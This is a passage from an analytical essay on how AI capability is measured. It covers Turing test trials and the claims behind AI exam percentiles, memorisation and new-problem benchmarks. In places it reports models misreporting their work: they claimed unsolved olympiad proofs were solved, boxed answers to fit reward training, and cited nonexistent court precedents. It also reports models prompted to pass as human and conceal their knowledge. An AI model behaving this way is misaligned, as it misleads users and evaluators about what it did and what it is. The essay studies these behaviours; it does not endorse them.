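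Searle and Dennett disagree about whether something could have every ability that normally goes with understanding and still not understand. Shieber contrasts faking a cold with faking fluency in Italian. A boy can fake a cold to get out of school, because a cold has a hidden cause as well as symptoms. But if someone chats with you for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say he is only pretending to be fluent. Searle thinks intelligence is like the cold, while Dennett thinks it is like fluency in Italian.

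We can measure generality without settling whether Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese, because Searle grants that the room can answer whatever people ask it. If the room existed, it would be useful to anyone who wanted a question answered in Chinese.

### French's subcognitive questions

Robert French argued in 1990 that the Turing test is too hard. He imagined an island where the only flying things anyone has seen are seagulls. Something passes the islanders' test for flight only if they cannot tell it from a seagull, so helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fail.

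French thought that a judge could expose any machine that had not lived a human life by asking what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on associations people are barely aware of having. For example, the judge might ask how good a name "Flugly" is for a child's teddy bear or for a glamorous film star, or how good a banana split is as medicine. The judge would ask a sample of people the same questions beforehand, then see which witness's answers were closer to theirs. A machine could be extremely intelligent and still get them wrong because it lacked the experiences behind these associations, such as having a sore throat as a child.

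The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this kind of complaint irrelevant, because Turing said only that a pass gives good grounds for attributing intelligence. But French's argument does help us interpret a failure. GPT-4-Turbo's heavy loss in the Christchurch trial showed that it was not convincingly human, but gave little evidence of how intelligent it was.

French's questions may also be easier for language models than for the machines he had in mind. The models learn from text by people who have had childhoods and sore throats, and some of the associations formed through such experiences must appear in that text.

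### Proudfoot on the judge's response

Block also complained that people are poor judges. They might reject an intelligent machine because its style was too machine-like, or accept an unintelligent one, as some people did with ELIZA. He thought it silly that whether a machine thinks could depend on how gullible its judges are.

Proudfoot, one of the researchers behind the Christchurch trial, reads Turing as accepting a version of this idea. In a 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an emotional concept, and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Proudfoot takes this to mean that intelligence, somewhat like colour, depends partly on how observers respond. On this reading, a machine is intelligent if it seems so to an average judge in the conditions of the game, just as a tomato is red if it looks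 red to normal people in normal light. The conditions matter because people readily see minds in simple things. A judge who knows that one witness is a machine, and can compare it with a real person, has good reason to be on guard.

This is an attractive reading of Turing, and it explains why he wanted ordinary people as judges. It is harder to apply to recent trials, because the judges say which witness seems human, which is no longer a good guide to which one seems intelligent. Some judges correctly picked the human because that witness didn't know something an AI would know. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the preprint of Jones and Bergen's trial, suggests that people now look for social intelligence because computers have become so good at logic and arithmetic.

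### What the recent trials support

The quick-probe assumption depends on judges testing what the machine can do. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk, and few tested the witnesses' knowledge or reasoning. Shieber's statistics apply to questions chosen at random from the whole range of possible questions, but most of these judges' questions came from a small part of that range. Shieber discusses a more extreme case, the "cooked demo", in which a judge asks only about things that the machine's makers have prepared it for. The transcript looks like a pass but gives an outsider no evidence of the machine's general ability. Nobody rigged Jones and Bergen's games, but small talk reveals little about the range of a system's abilities.

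The effect of the prompt also makes it harder to take a pass as evidence of general intelligence. The persona prompt told GPT-4.5 that it did not have "expansive world knowledge", that it should not pretend otherwise, and that most of its replies should be shorter than five words. With this prompt, it won twice as often as with the plain one. The prompt also changed the model's tone and punctuation, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from seeming to know less. But all of these changes were to the model's manner, and its abilities stayed the same. Turing anticipated something like this in 1950, when he wrote that a machine playing the game would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

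ELIZA's score makes it even harder to treat win rates as a measure of intelligence. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o with the plain prompt, even though it can't write a working program, summarise a contract or translate between dozens of languages, all of which GPT-4o can do. The test may measure something worthwhile, but it can't be measuring the range of things a system can do.

Jones and Bergen mostly agree. They describe the test as measuring humanlikeness and not intelligence directly, and say that at its core it measures substitutability, meaning whether a system can take a person's place without the other party noticing. They also regard it as an exacting measure of a narrower ability, making people falsely believe they are talking to a person. On this reading, small talk is much less of a problem, because fraudsters, lonely people and customers with a simple query make small talk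 too. For them, the important fact is that GPT-4.5 could pass as a stranger in a short chat. The result doesn't show that it could impersonate someone to their friends or replace someone in a job, where it would also have to do the work.

Jones and Bergen go too far when they argue that superficial flaws could make a machine lose a three-party game but superficial tricks could not make it win. They reason that the machine has to seem more human than the actual person it is up against. But if judges decide mostly by style, as many said they did, a machine with a more convincing style can beat a person who happens to write stiffly. The underlying model clearly contributed something, though, because GPT-4.5 did better than LLaMa-3.1 with the same persona.

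Other researchers still connect the test with general intelligence. Temtsin and colleagues call a pass evidence of human-like intelligence and a marker for AGI in business and law, although they deny that GPT-4-Turbo has passed. The recent passes are also used as evidence in a 2026 argument that human-level AI is already here. On Moor's view, a pass must be at least some evidence. How strong it is depends on how likely a system without general ability would be to pass the same test. In five minutes of small talk, a system that is good at little except chatting might do almost as well as one that can also prove theorems.

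What a pass shows also depends on what the machine's makers were trying to achieve. The LessWrong essay *The flawed Turing test* imagines an AI designed to track rats across a city. If it unexpectedly passed a Turing test, that would be impressive evidence of intelligence, but a pass by a machine designed to pass is much weaker evidence. GPT-4.5 falls between these cases. OpenAI built it as a general-purpose model, but Jones and Bergen chose it and the persona because they had already done well at the game.

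These trials therefore support the substitutability reading much better. The good evidence that current models have broad abilities comes mainly from other tests. For a Turing test to add much to that evidence, the judges would have to ask searching questions on a wide range of topics. It might help to recruit experts in AI or psychology as judges and to pay judges for being right, as Jones and Bergen suggest.

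### Who supplies the goal

The test is an even weaker measure of agency. In Jones and Bergen's trial, the prompt gave each language model the goal of seeming human. The persona prompt also supplied many of the means, such as leaving out full stops, and told the model not to try very hard to convince anyone. The model only had to answer each message as it came.

Passing the test shows a little, because the model has to keep up a pretence for several exchanges, invent details that fit it, and deal with questions that nobody scripted. In a test that lasted days, it would also have to remember its lies and recover from mistakes, and the judge might ask it to do things as well as talk about them. Jones and Bergen think longer tests could better show how well models would sustain a long scam.

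Even then, a pass would not show that the machine would have adopted the goal unprompted, or would pursue another goal when nobody was sending it messages. Block's table would pass an hour-long test without pursuing any goal. A machine with firm goals of its own could also easily fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that, for moral reasons, refuses to lie. A judge could catch it by asking whether it is a machine.

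## How an AI takes the SAT or the bar exam and gets a percentile

An AI's exam percentile depends partly on people's choices, even though the answer key and fixed scale make it look more objective than a Turing test judge's verdict. Somebody has to find the questions, decide how to present them to the model, mark any essays, combine the parts into a total and choose a group of people to compare the total with. The choice of comparison group alone can halve a model's percentile.

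### Exam-taking programs before chatbots

Researchers tested computers on exam questions long before chatbots could take exams. In the mid-2000s Peter Turney, a Canadian computer scientist, wrote a program for SAT analogy questions, which ask for the pair of words related in the same way as a given pair, such as "mason" and "stone". The program compared the phrases that joined such pairs in a huge collection of text, and got 56% of 374 questions right, about the same as the average college applicant. Turney made the modest claim that this was progress in recognising relations between words. In 2015 a program called GeoS, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, solved 49% of a set of official SAT geometry questions by turning the text and the diagram into formal statements.

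Japan's Todai Robot project, which began in 2011, aimed to get a program into the University of Tokyo by 2021. Its leader, Noriko Arai, wanted to find out which human skills machines could replace. By 2016 the program scored well enough on mock exams to get into many other Japanese universities, but her team gave up on Tokyo because the program could not understand what it read. In 2019 the Allen Institute's Aristo answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on a New York science exam for eighth-graders. Its makers thought science exams were a more practical measure of progress than the Turing test because they require language, reasoning and some common sense, but did not consider them a full test of intelligence.

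Teams spent years building each of these programs for one exam or one type of question. A pass could therefore provide only limited evidence of generality, however hard the exam was. OpenAI, by contrast, tested GPT-4 on dozens of exams without having built it for any particular one.

### How OpenAI ran and scored the exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results for 34 exams or parts of exams, including three levels of sommelier theory questions. The questions came from recent, publicly available official exams or from practice exams in study guides that OpenAI bought. Some questions were in GPT-4's training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two results.

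For multiple-choice sections, the prompt began with worked examples from a similar exam. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each new question, and OpenAI extracted the answer letter from it. OpenAI had two versions of most exams. It adjusted its method on the first and ran the second once for the final score, which guards against tuning the prompt until the score looks good.

OpenAI gave GPT-4 each written question only once, with a simple instruction. For formal essays, it added a good sample essay to the prompt because GPT-4 might otherwise have been too terse. One or two outside contractors with experience marking such essays graded them. OpenAI marked the other written answers itself, following the official rubrics. When a written question included a diagram, OpenAI described it in words, so GPT-4 had help interpreting it that students don't get.

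Each exam has its own way of turning answers into a score. The simplest was that of the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, where the score was the share of right answers multiplied by 40, plus 130. GPT-4's 163 on the quantitative section means it got 82.5% right. For the SAT, which American students still took on paper at the time, OpenAI used a conversion chart from an official sample test, republished by a test-preparation site. For most exams, OpenAI then looked up the percentile in published score distributions.

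These are some of the strongest and weakest results.

| Exam | GPT-4 | Percentile | GPT-3.5 | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Reading and Writing | 710 of 800 | 93rd | 670 | 87th |
| SAT Math | 700 of 800 | 89th | 590 | 70th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 | 88th | 149 | 40th |
| Uniform Bar Examination | 298 of 400 | 90th | 213 | 10th |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 | 54th | 4 | 54th |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 of 5 | 43rd to 59th | 1 | 0 to 7th |
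| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 8th to 22nd | 2 | 8th to 22nd |
| AMC 10 (mathematics contest) | 30 of 150 | 6th to 12th | 36 | 10th to 19th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 392 | below 5th | 260 | below 5th |

The AMC 10 is a contest for students in tenth grade or below. It has 25 questions with five options each, and a right answer earns six points, so guessing every answer would score 30 on average. It would be very odd for a student to get 700 in SAT Math but do no better than chance on the AMC 10.

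Each of GPT-4's percentiles compares it with a different group of people. Students who enter a mathematics contest are usually more interested in mathematics than those who take the SAT, and LSAT candidates have finished or nearly finished college. GPT-4's 88th percentile on the LSAT therefore puts it ahead of a better-educated group than its 89th percentile in SAT Math does.

The method also partly explains some of the low results. To get a Codeforces rating, OpenAI simulated repeated entries in ten past contests and averaged the results. GPT-4 solved no problems in about half of these simulations, and each of those counted as a rating of zero, which pulled its average down to 392. Its rating on its best contest was about 1300. A human programmer rated 392 would be weak, but GPT-4 seems to have done decently in some contests and very badly in others.

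### GPT-4 takes the bar exam

OpenAI left the bar exam to outside collaborators. Two of them, the law professors Michael Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz, had already tested GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice bar questions. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), they reported a best result of 50.3% and predicted that a model might pass the multiple-choice part within 18 months. About three months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed the whole exam.

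Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) give the full account in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*. For the multiple-choice half, they used an official 200-question practice exam and averaged several runs with different prompts and settings. GPT-4 got 75.7% right, which converts to about 157 out of 200 on the examiners' scale. Students on the bar examiners' own practice platform got 68% right. GPT-4 did better than the students in five of seven subjects, but worse in constitutional law and torts.

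The written half consisted of six essay questions and two practical tasks from the July 2022 exam. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question one part at a time and lightly reworded the parts into complete sentences, because this produced more detailed answers. Human candidates see the whole question at once and have to manage their time and the length of their answers.

The practical tasks take place in invented states with their own laws, and candidates must rely only on the materials supplied. In one task, the answer depended on which state's law applied to a couple's annulment. GPT-4 chose the right state, while ChatGPT chose the wrong one. Katz had expected a language model to mix in real law from its training and was surprised at how well GPT-4 kept to the materials. He called the result evidence of "something akin to but not really fully the same as actual reasoning" in Chicago-Kent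 College of Law's *Just the Beginning*. GPT-4 made some real mistakes in the essays, for example about who should receive the assets of an invalid trust.

Two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a practising lawyer, marked the written answers together. They compared them with successful answers by real candidates and gave GPT-4 an average of 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the practical tasks. Other lawyers looked at samples and gave the same marks or higher. The total came to 157 + 84 + 56 = 297. (OpenAI's 298 has one more point for the multiple-choice half.)

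The 84 points for essays and 56 for practical tasks are each 70% of the points available (120 and 80), the same proportion as 4.2 out of 6. On the real exam, examiners instead scale the written scores to have about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores. A real candidate with a 4.2 might therefore get more or less than 140 points for the written half, depending on how well everyone else wrote.

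Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, raises further problems with the marking. Official graders are trained, have a detailed rubric for each question, and first mark 30 anonymous practice essays until they agree on what each mark means. As far as their paper shows, Katz and his co-author had no such rubric or training, and they knew they were marking a machine's answers. They compared these with answers by people who had passed, but the marks those answers had received are unknown. Two of the paper's four authors also had a commercial interest in the result, since they came from Casetext, a company that was about to launch a legal assistant powered by GPT-4.

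These are serious objections to the figure of 140, but GPT-4 probably still passed. Most states that use the exam would accept 270 points. GPT-4 scored 157 on the multiple-choice half, so it needed only 113 on the written half, or an average of about 3.4 out of 6 by the researchers' conversion. It would have failed only if the researchers had graded its written answers far too generously.

The multiple-choice score is more reliable. Martínez reran that half of the exam 50 times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made no significant difference, but changing the prompt did. GPT-4 got 70.9% when the prompt simply asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt described the exam, set out the format and gave worked examples. These results correspond to roughly 150 and 164 points, or the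 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time candidates.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

At the time, the organisation that writes the bar exam did not publish percentiles for it, so people used conversion charts that Illinois had published for its own similar exam until 2019. In a footnote to the March 2023 draft of their paper, Katz and colleagues wrote that a chart from a recent exam would put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. OpenAI repeated the figure in the first paragraph of its report without citing a source, and it became one of the best-known claims about GPT-4.

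Martínez found that the figure matches the Illinois chart for February 2019, where 300 points is at the 90th percentile. But most February candidates have failed the exam before. The median score on the February chart was about 264, compared with 282 in July.

He then worked out GPT-4's rank in other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
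| Illinois candidates, February | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois candidates, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from another Illinois chart. No chart existed for the last two groups, so Martínez estimated their figures. He assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Their average on the multiple-choice half was 143.8, and since the two halves have about the same average, he doubled this to get 287.6 for the whole exam.

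He also needed the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. He got it from New York's pass mark and pass rate, using the formula

σ = (x − μ) / z

where x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the number of standard deviations between the pass mark and the average, which follows from the share of candidates who failed. The percentiles in his paper imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. A score of 298 is then about 0.3 standard deviations above the average, higher than about 62% of first-time candidates.

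About 31% of first-time candidates would score below 270. To compare GPT-4 only with those who passed, we leave these people out of both the group it beat and the total:

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%

Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group, but his tables and the calculation both give the 45th.

The 15th percentile for written answers is less certain. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam. But some people with weak essays pass because they do well on the multiple-choice half, and GPT-4 would have beaten some of them. Its true rank was therefore probably a little higher, if we accept its written score of 140. If the markers gave it nine points too many, its written answers would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates.

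Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism and stood by the 90th percentile, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called the figure conservative because they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and because the comparison used results from before the pandemic, when law students may have been better prepared. They also said they would clear up misunderstandings in the final version of their paper. Turner reports in *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* that when he asked OpenAI about the study, a spokesperson referred him to the line in the company's report about who ran the exam.

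Neither reason addresses the problem with February. Stricter essay marking would affect GPT-4's score but not the group it is compared with. The July chart that Martínez used also predates the pandemic, so any adjustment for falling standards would raise his 68th percentile too. The 90th percentile fairly described GPT-4's rank among February candidates, but hardly anyone who read that it had beaten 90% of test-takers would have guessed that most of those test-takers had failed before.

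Two nearly identical press releases ranked GPT-4's bar exam performance differently. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* reported that GPT-4 had scored 75% on the exam, though this was only its multiple-choice result, and put it in the 90th percentile. Bucerius Law School's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center collaborate on GPT 4 evaluation paper* gave the same score but put GPT-4 in the top 15%.

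Percentiles also exaggerate some improvements and hide others. On the July chart, every ten points between 270 and 310 raises a candidate by about 11 percentile points, because many people score in that range. From 340 to 360, the percentile barely changes. GPT-3.5's score of 213 would put it at about the 1st percentile of July candidates, so the jump to GPT-4 was very large on any of these comparisons. But a later model could improve by just as many points and barely change its rank.

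Percentiles may not matter much for a licensing exam. Law schools compare applicants' LSAT scores, so a higher score helps an applicant get in. But a bar candidate who scores 298 gets the same licence as one who scores 270, so candidates have little reason to aim for more than a pass.

### The Japanese bar exam in 2026

More recently, researchers in Japan have tested language models on the official format and scoring rules of the national bar exam. Its multiple-choice section has three subjects and 175 points. Candidates must reach a pass mark that changes every year and get at least 40% of the points in each subject.

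The questions are harder to guess than ordinary multiple-choice ones. A question might list several statements about criminal procedure and ask which are true, so that the answer is a string of digits such as 212. The exam scores some answers as a group. If a group of five answers is worth four points, a candidate gets two points with one mistake and none with two.

Many earlier studies of AI on the Japanese bar exam took questions that combine several statements and split them into separate true-or-false items. Shin (2026), in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, kept the original questions and tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the 2024 exam. Without extra training, the model averaged 67 points, well below the pass mark of 93. It averaged 94.7 after it was trained on the 2019 to 2023 exams in their original format and given a second step to check its own answers.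 When it was trained instead on a much larger set of true-or-false statements, it scored 64 without the checking step and 80.7 with it. Knowing whether single statements are true was evidently not enough to do well on questions that combine them.

Shin believed this was the first time a language model had passed without changes to the questions or scoring. That now looks doubtful, because his next paper cites 2025 results of about 115 to 118 on the same exam for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

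*XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) introduces a model that specialises in Japanese law and compares it with Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026.

| | 2024 exam | 2026 exam |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 93 | 99 |
| Average candidate | not given | 118.1 |
| Average successful candidate | not given | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.1 after training, with checking | 94.7 | not tested |
| XLaw-JP-27B | 129 | 130 |
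| Claude Opus 5.5 | 173 | 171 |

On these figures, Claude Opus 5.5 lost only two points on one exam and four on the other. A better model could score only slightly higher, so these exams can hardly distinguish between the two.

XLaw-JP-27B also did better than the average successful candidate in 2026, but it could search the text of more than 8,000 laws and about 31,000 summaries of court decisions, and its score came from a vote among four attempts. Single attempts averaged 115.8, slightly below the average candidate. The general model Shin built it from scored 88 without the legal library and would have failed. On the 2025 exam, two of four single attempts had totals well above the pass mark but would still have failed because of their constitutional law scores.

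Despite that success, it failed Japan's patent attorney exam, where it answered 62 of 120 questions correctly and needed 78. It got 12 of the 40 questions on patents and utility models right, not far above the eight expected from guessing. The two exams have more in common with each other than with chemistry or English literature, yet it passed only one, so passing one law exam is weak evidence of ability even in other areas of law.

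No official examiner took part. Shin, who developed XLaw-JP-27B and so had an interest in the comparison, applied the Justice Ministry's scoring rules himself. This matters less for multiple-choice questions than it did for GPT-4's essays, because anyone with the answer key should get the same total.

The Japanese exam also has a written section, and people outside the companies that made the models have marked AI answers to it. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) asked seven legal experts from a university law faculty to mark 189 answers by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus. The answers averaged 25.6 out of 100, just above the 25 needed to avoid immediate failure in the real exam. None reached the top grade. The experts often complained that the models did not apply the law closely to the facts of the case. A separate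 check found that two thirds of the court precedents in the answers were wrong or did not exist.

The results for o3 are especially useful because it has scores for both sections. It passed the multiple-choice section comfortably, at least on the reported total, but its essays averaged about 30 out of 100. The comparison is not exact, because the essay questions came from earlier years and nobody knows whether o3 had a legal library for the multiple-choice test. All three models are also much older than Claude Opus 5.5, which may write far better essays, though we can't tell from its 171 points.

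## Remembered questions, reworded questions and newly written exams

A high exam score may mean only that the model had read the questions before. Language models learn from a large part of the public internet, including past exam papers, answer keys and forums where students discuss exams. Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so most of the evidence of memorization is indirect. Researchers compare a model's scores on old and recent questions, reword questions, or give models newly written exams.

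### Copying, paraphrase and practice

Suppose a bar exam includes a question about who owns a field after a badly drafted sale. The model may have read that exact question and its answer. It may have read a reworded version, with a barn instead of a field and different names for the parties, where the same rule gives the same answer. Or it may have read neither, but have read thousands of other property questions and learned which rules examiners often test and which wrong answers they often include.

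A person who got hold of an exam question or a paraphrase of it beforehand would be cheating. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* points out that examiners disqualify such a person whatever the score, because a score matters only for what we can infer from it. Practising on other questions is fair, and exam boards publish past papers for this purpose.

Practice does little to weaken the inference from a person's exam score to their ability, because people can only do so much of it. After a few dozen papers, a student has to learn more law to keep improving. A language model, however, can read nearly every practice question ever published. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call memorisation a spectrum. They argue that even if a model has never seen a particular question, it has seen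 others similar enough that it can answer with shallower reasoning than a person would need. They add that bar exam questions are more like each other than like a lawyer's work, so training on any exam questions could make a model look more useful than it is.

Practice still has value. A model that could answer every new bar question by comparing it with thousands of old ones would have a real ability to answer bar questions, but its score would be weaker evidence that it could do anything else.

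GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school maths word problems, divided into training questions and test questions. OpenAI included some of the training questions in GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 then got 92% of the test questions right. OpenAI advised readers to treat this score as between that of an unprepared model and that of a model tuned for the test.

### OpenAI's search for exam questions

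To find copied exam questions, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each question and from the training text. It then searched the training text for three random 50-character strings from the question. If any of them appeared, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. The share of contaminated questions varied widely between exams.

| Multiple-choice exam | Questions found in training data | GPT-4 correct on those | GPT-4 correct on the rest |
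|---|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature | 82% | 76% | 60% |
| LSAT | 39% | 64% | 84% |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 71% | 88% |
| AP World History | 27% | 100% | 93% |
| SAT Math | 7% | 100% | 87% |

OpenAI found no matches for the bar exam. Across all the exams, GPT-4 did worse on the matched questions about as often as it did better, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on the results.

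The LSAT result is odd because having a question in the training data should not make it harder. One possible explanation is that the search covered only the text of the question, not the answer. A match might mean that GPT-4's training data included a passage but not what the examiners asked about it. This would also explain why AP English Literature, an exam about published writing, had so many matches. Some of the comparisons also rest on very few questions. The 60% for AP English Literature is six right answers out of ten, and the 100% for SAT Math is four out of four.

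OpenAI acknowledged that a small difference between the exam and the training text could hide a match. Whether it does depends on the question. One of the word problems discussed below has a boy picking kiwis over three days, and every stretch of 50 characters includes the word "kiwis". If the training data had contained the same problem about plums, the search would not have found it. If a single number were changed in a long bar exam question, at least one of the three strings would usually not include that number and would still match. OpenAI also did not search the much smaller set of examples it used to turn GPT-4 into a chatbot, though it thought contamination there was unlikely.

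Missed paraphrases also undermine the comparison in the table. If many of "the rest" were reworded versions of questions in GPT-4's training data, the model could have scored similarly on both groups by relying on memory.

### Coding problems before and after the cutoff

Narayanan and Kapoor called OpenAI's search "superficial and sloppy". Their best evidence of memorisation came from the Codeforces programming contests, where every problem has a date. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. They report a test by Horace He in which GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried easy problems from different parts of 2021, GPT-4 regularly solved those from before September 5 but none from after September 12.

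There is no obvious other explanation, because easy problems are unlikely to have become much harder within a week. Another test also pointed to memorization. When AI Snake Oil gave GPT-4 only the title of a problem, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, though it had no internet access.

GPT-4's low Codeforces rating came from recent problems, so memory did not inflate it. Narayanan and Kapoor could not repeat the comparison for the other exams because they had no clean way to sort those questions by date. Their result therefore shows that GPT-4 could rely almost entirely on memory for one kind of question, but it does not show that GPT-4 did so on the SAT. There is some evidence that it did not do so on the bar exam, since the essay questions came from July 2022, ten months after the cutoff, and GPT-4 still wrote what look like passing answers.

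### Changing the question

If a model has memorised an answer, changing the numbers in the question should make it fail. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions.

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was higher than the typical score on the new versions, as one would expect if some of the originals had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. But the drops were mostly modest, and GPT-4o's was negligible, whereas a model that had only memorized the original answers would have scored close to zero on the new versions.

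The same researchers got much larger drops by adding an irrelevant detail. Here is one pair of questions, slightly shortened.

- **Without the detail:** Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number. How many kiwis does he have?
- **With the detail:** The same, except that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average.

The answer to both is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On questions of this kind, accuracy fell most for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini, by more than 65%. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time, also did significantly worse. Most models did no better after seeing eight worked solutions to the same question with different numbers and without the irrelevant detail.

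Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns from their training rather than reasoning. Subtracting the small kiwis does look like pattern matching, because most school problems are written so that every number gets used. But the mistake comes from too much practice on one format, and it doesn't show that the model remembered any particular question. The model also has to decide whether the extra detail matters, so the question may be harder than the version without it, and some children would probably make the same mistake.

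*Adaptive Multi-Expert Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Routing and Uncertainty-Guided Aggregation* (2026) summarises results on GSM-Plus, another altered version of GSM8K. GPT-4's score fell from 93% on the original questions to 86% on the altered ones. The score of MetaMath-7B, a small model with extra training on maths problems, fell from 67% to 44%. LLaMA-2-7B, a general model of the same size, got only 8% of the altered questions right. The extra training had therefore taught MetaMath-7B a good deal of maths, though less than its score on the familiar questions suggested.

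Some models from 2025 still had trouble with irrelevant details. *BanglaMATH* (2025) tested models on Bengali maths problems for grades 6 to 8. The accuracy of the two best models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, fell by about 20% when the problems contained two such details. The drop might have been smaller in English.

By 2026 the best models' accuracy depended much less on how a problem was written. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from the mathematics competition AIME in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models with published parameters did much worse, and some scored zero when the text was badly scrambled.

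The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini are good evidence that these models don't depend on the exact wording, but weaker evidence that they aren't recalling answers. The AIME problems were from 2024 and 2025, and a model that had seen one might still recognise it and recall its answer if only the presentation changed. Changing the numbers prevents this because it changes the answer too. The averages also don't show whether GPT-5.4 would make the mistake with the small kiwis. Researchers were still looking for the cause of that mistake in September 2026, when *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) criticised earlier work for showing that models make it without finding where inside the model it arises.

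### Proofs for a new olympiad

Mathematics competitions are useful for testing AI because their organisers write hard new problems every year. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025. The models' scores showed real progress, but the comparison with older problems confirmed that contamination had affected earlier benchmarks.

Most of these competitions require only a final answer, such as a number, but the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) requires proofs. Students qualify through earlier competitions, including AIME, then have two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 problems to language models within hours of their release. They later added newer models, for a total of 11, and each model tried every problem four times.

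Four graders marked the proofs. All had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad or had reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them marked each problem independently, using a scheme that the researchers drew up from solutions on a mathematics forum and then checked. At first the graders did not know which model had written each proof, but this was not fully true for the five models added later.

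| Model | Average score out of 42 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 |
| The other seven models | 0.9 to 2.0 |

These results were very poor for systems that were about as good as the best human entrants in final-answer competitions. Only one of the seven weakest models' 168 solutions earned full marks. Students who fail to solve an olympiad problem usually know it, but the models nearly always wrote that they had solved it.

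Training explains the models' failure on the olympiad better than memorisation does, because they did well in several other competitions whose questions were also new. Developers often train a model by rewarding it for a correct final answer, which it has to put in a box so that software can find it. Many models boxed an answer even when the olympiad problem asked only for a proof. In one attempt at Problem 5, a model called QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then boxed the number 2. Others checked a few small cases and claimed that the pattern always held, which often works if only the final answer counts.

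A new exam also doesn't stay new for long. DeepSeek's winning model came out about two months after the olympiad, when solutions were already online. Petrov and colleagues say Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems were public. But *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the same research group, reports that the best score by any model released before the exam was just under 5%, which implies that Gemini came out afterwards. Only the low scores are certain to come from models that could not have seen the problems.

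Models did far better on the 2026 USAMO. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports 98% for GPT-5.5, 95% for GPT-5.4, 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.6. This time a panel of language models did the first marking, and people then reviewed every solution. GPT-5.5 probably didn't see the problems in training. It came out in April, the month after the exam, but training data usually ends well before a model's release, and GPT-5.4 scored only three points lower.

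The same group also submitted AI solutions to the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, in December 2025. The official jury marked the solutions, knowing that AI had written them. A DeepSeek model, with software that helped it write and check proofs, scored 86%, enough for a place among the top three human participants. The Putnam result is stronger evidence than the USAMO scores in one respect, because the researchers had no part in the marking.

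### The International Mathematical Olympiads of 2025 and 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) also sets six new proof problems, worth 42 points in total. AI companies use it as a showcase, so it matters who graded the answers and who announced the result.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's systems solved four problems, enough for a silver medal, but took two to three days. In 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026). Google DeepMind used the word "officially" in the title of its announcement, cited in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). Five human contestants got full marks that year.

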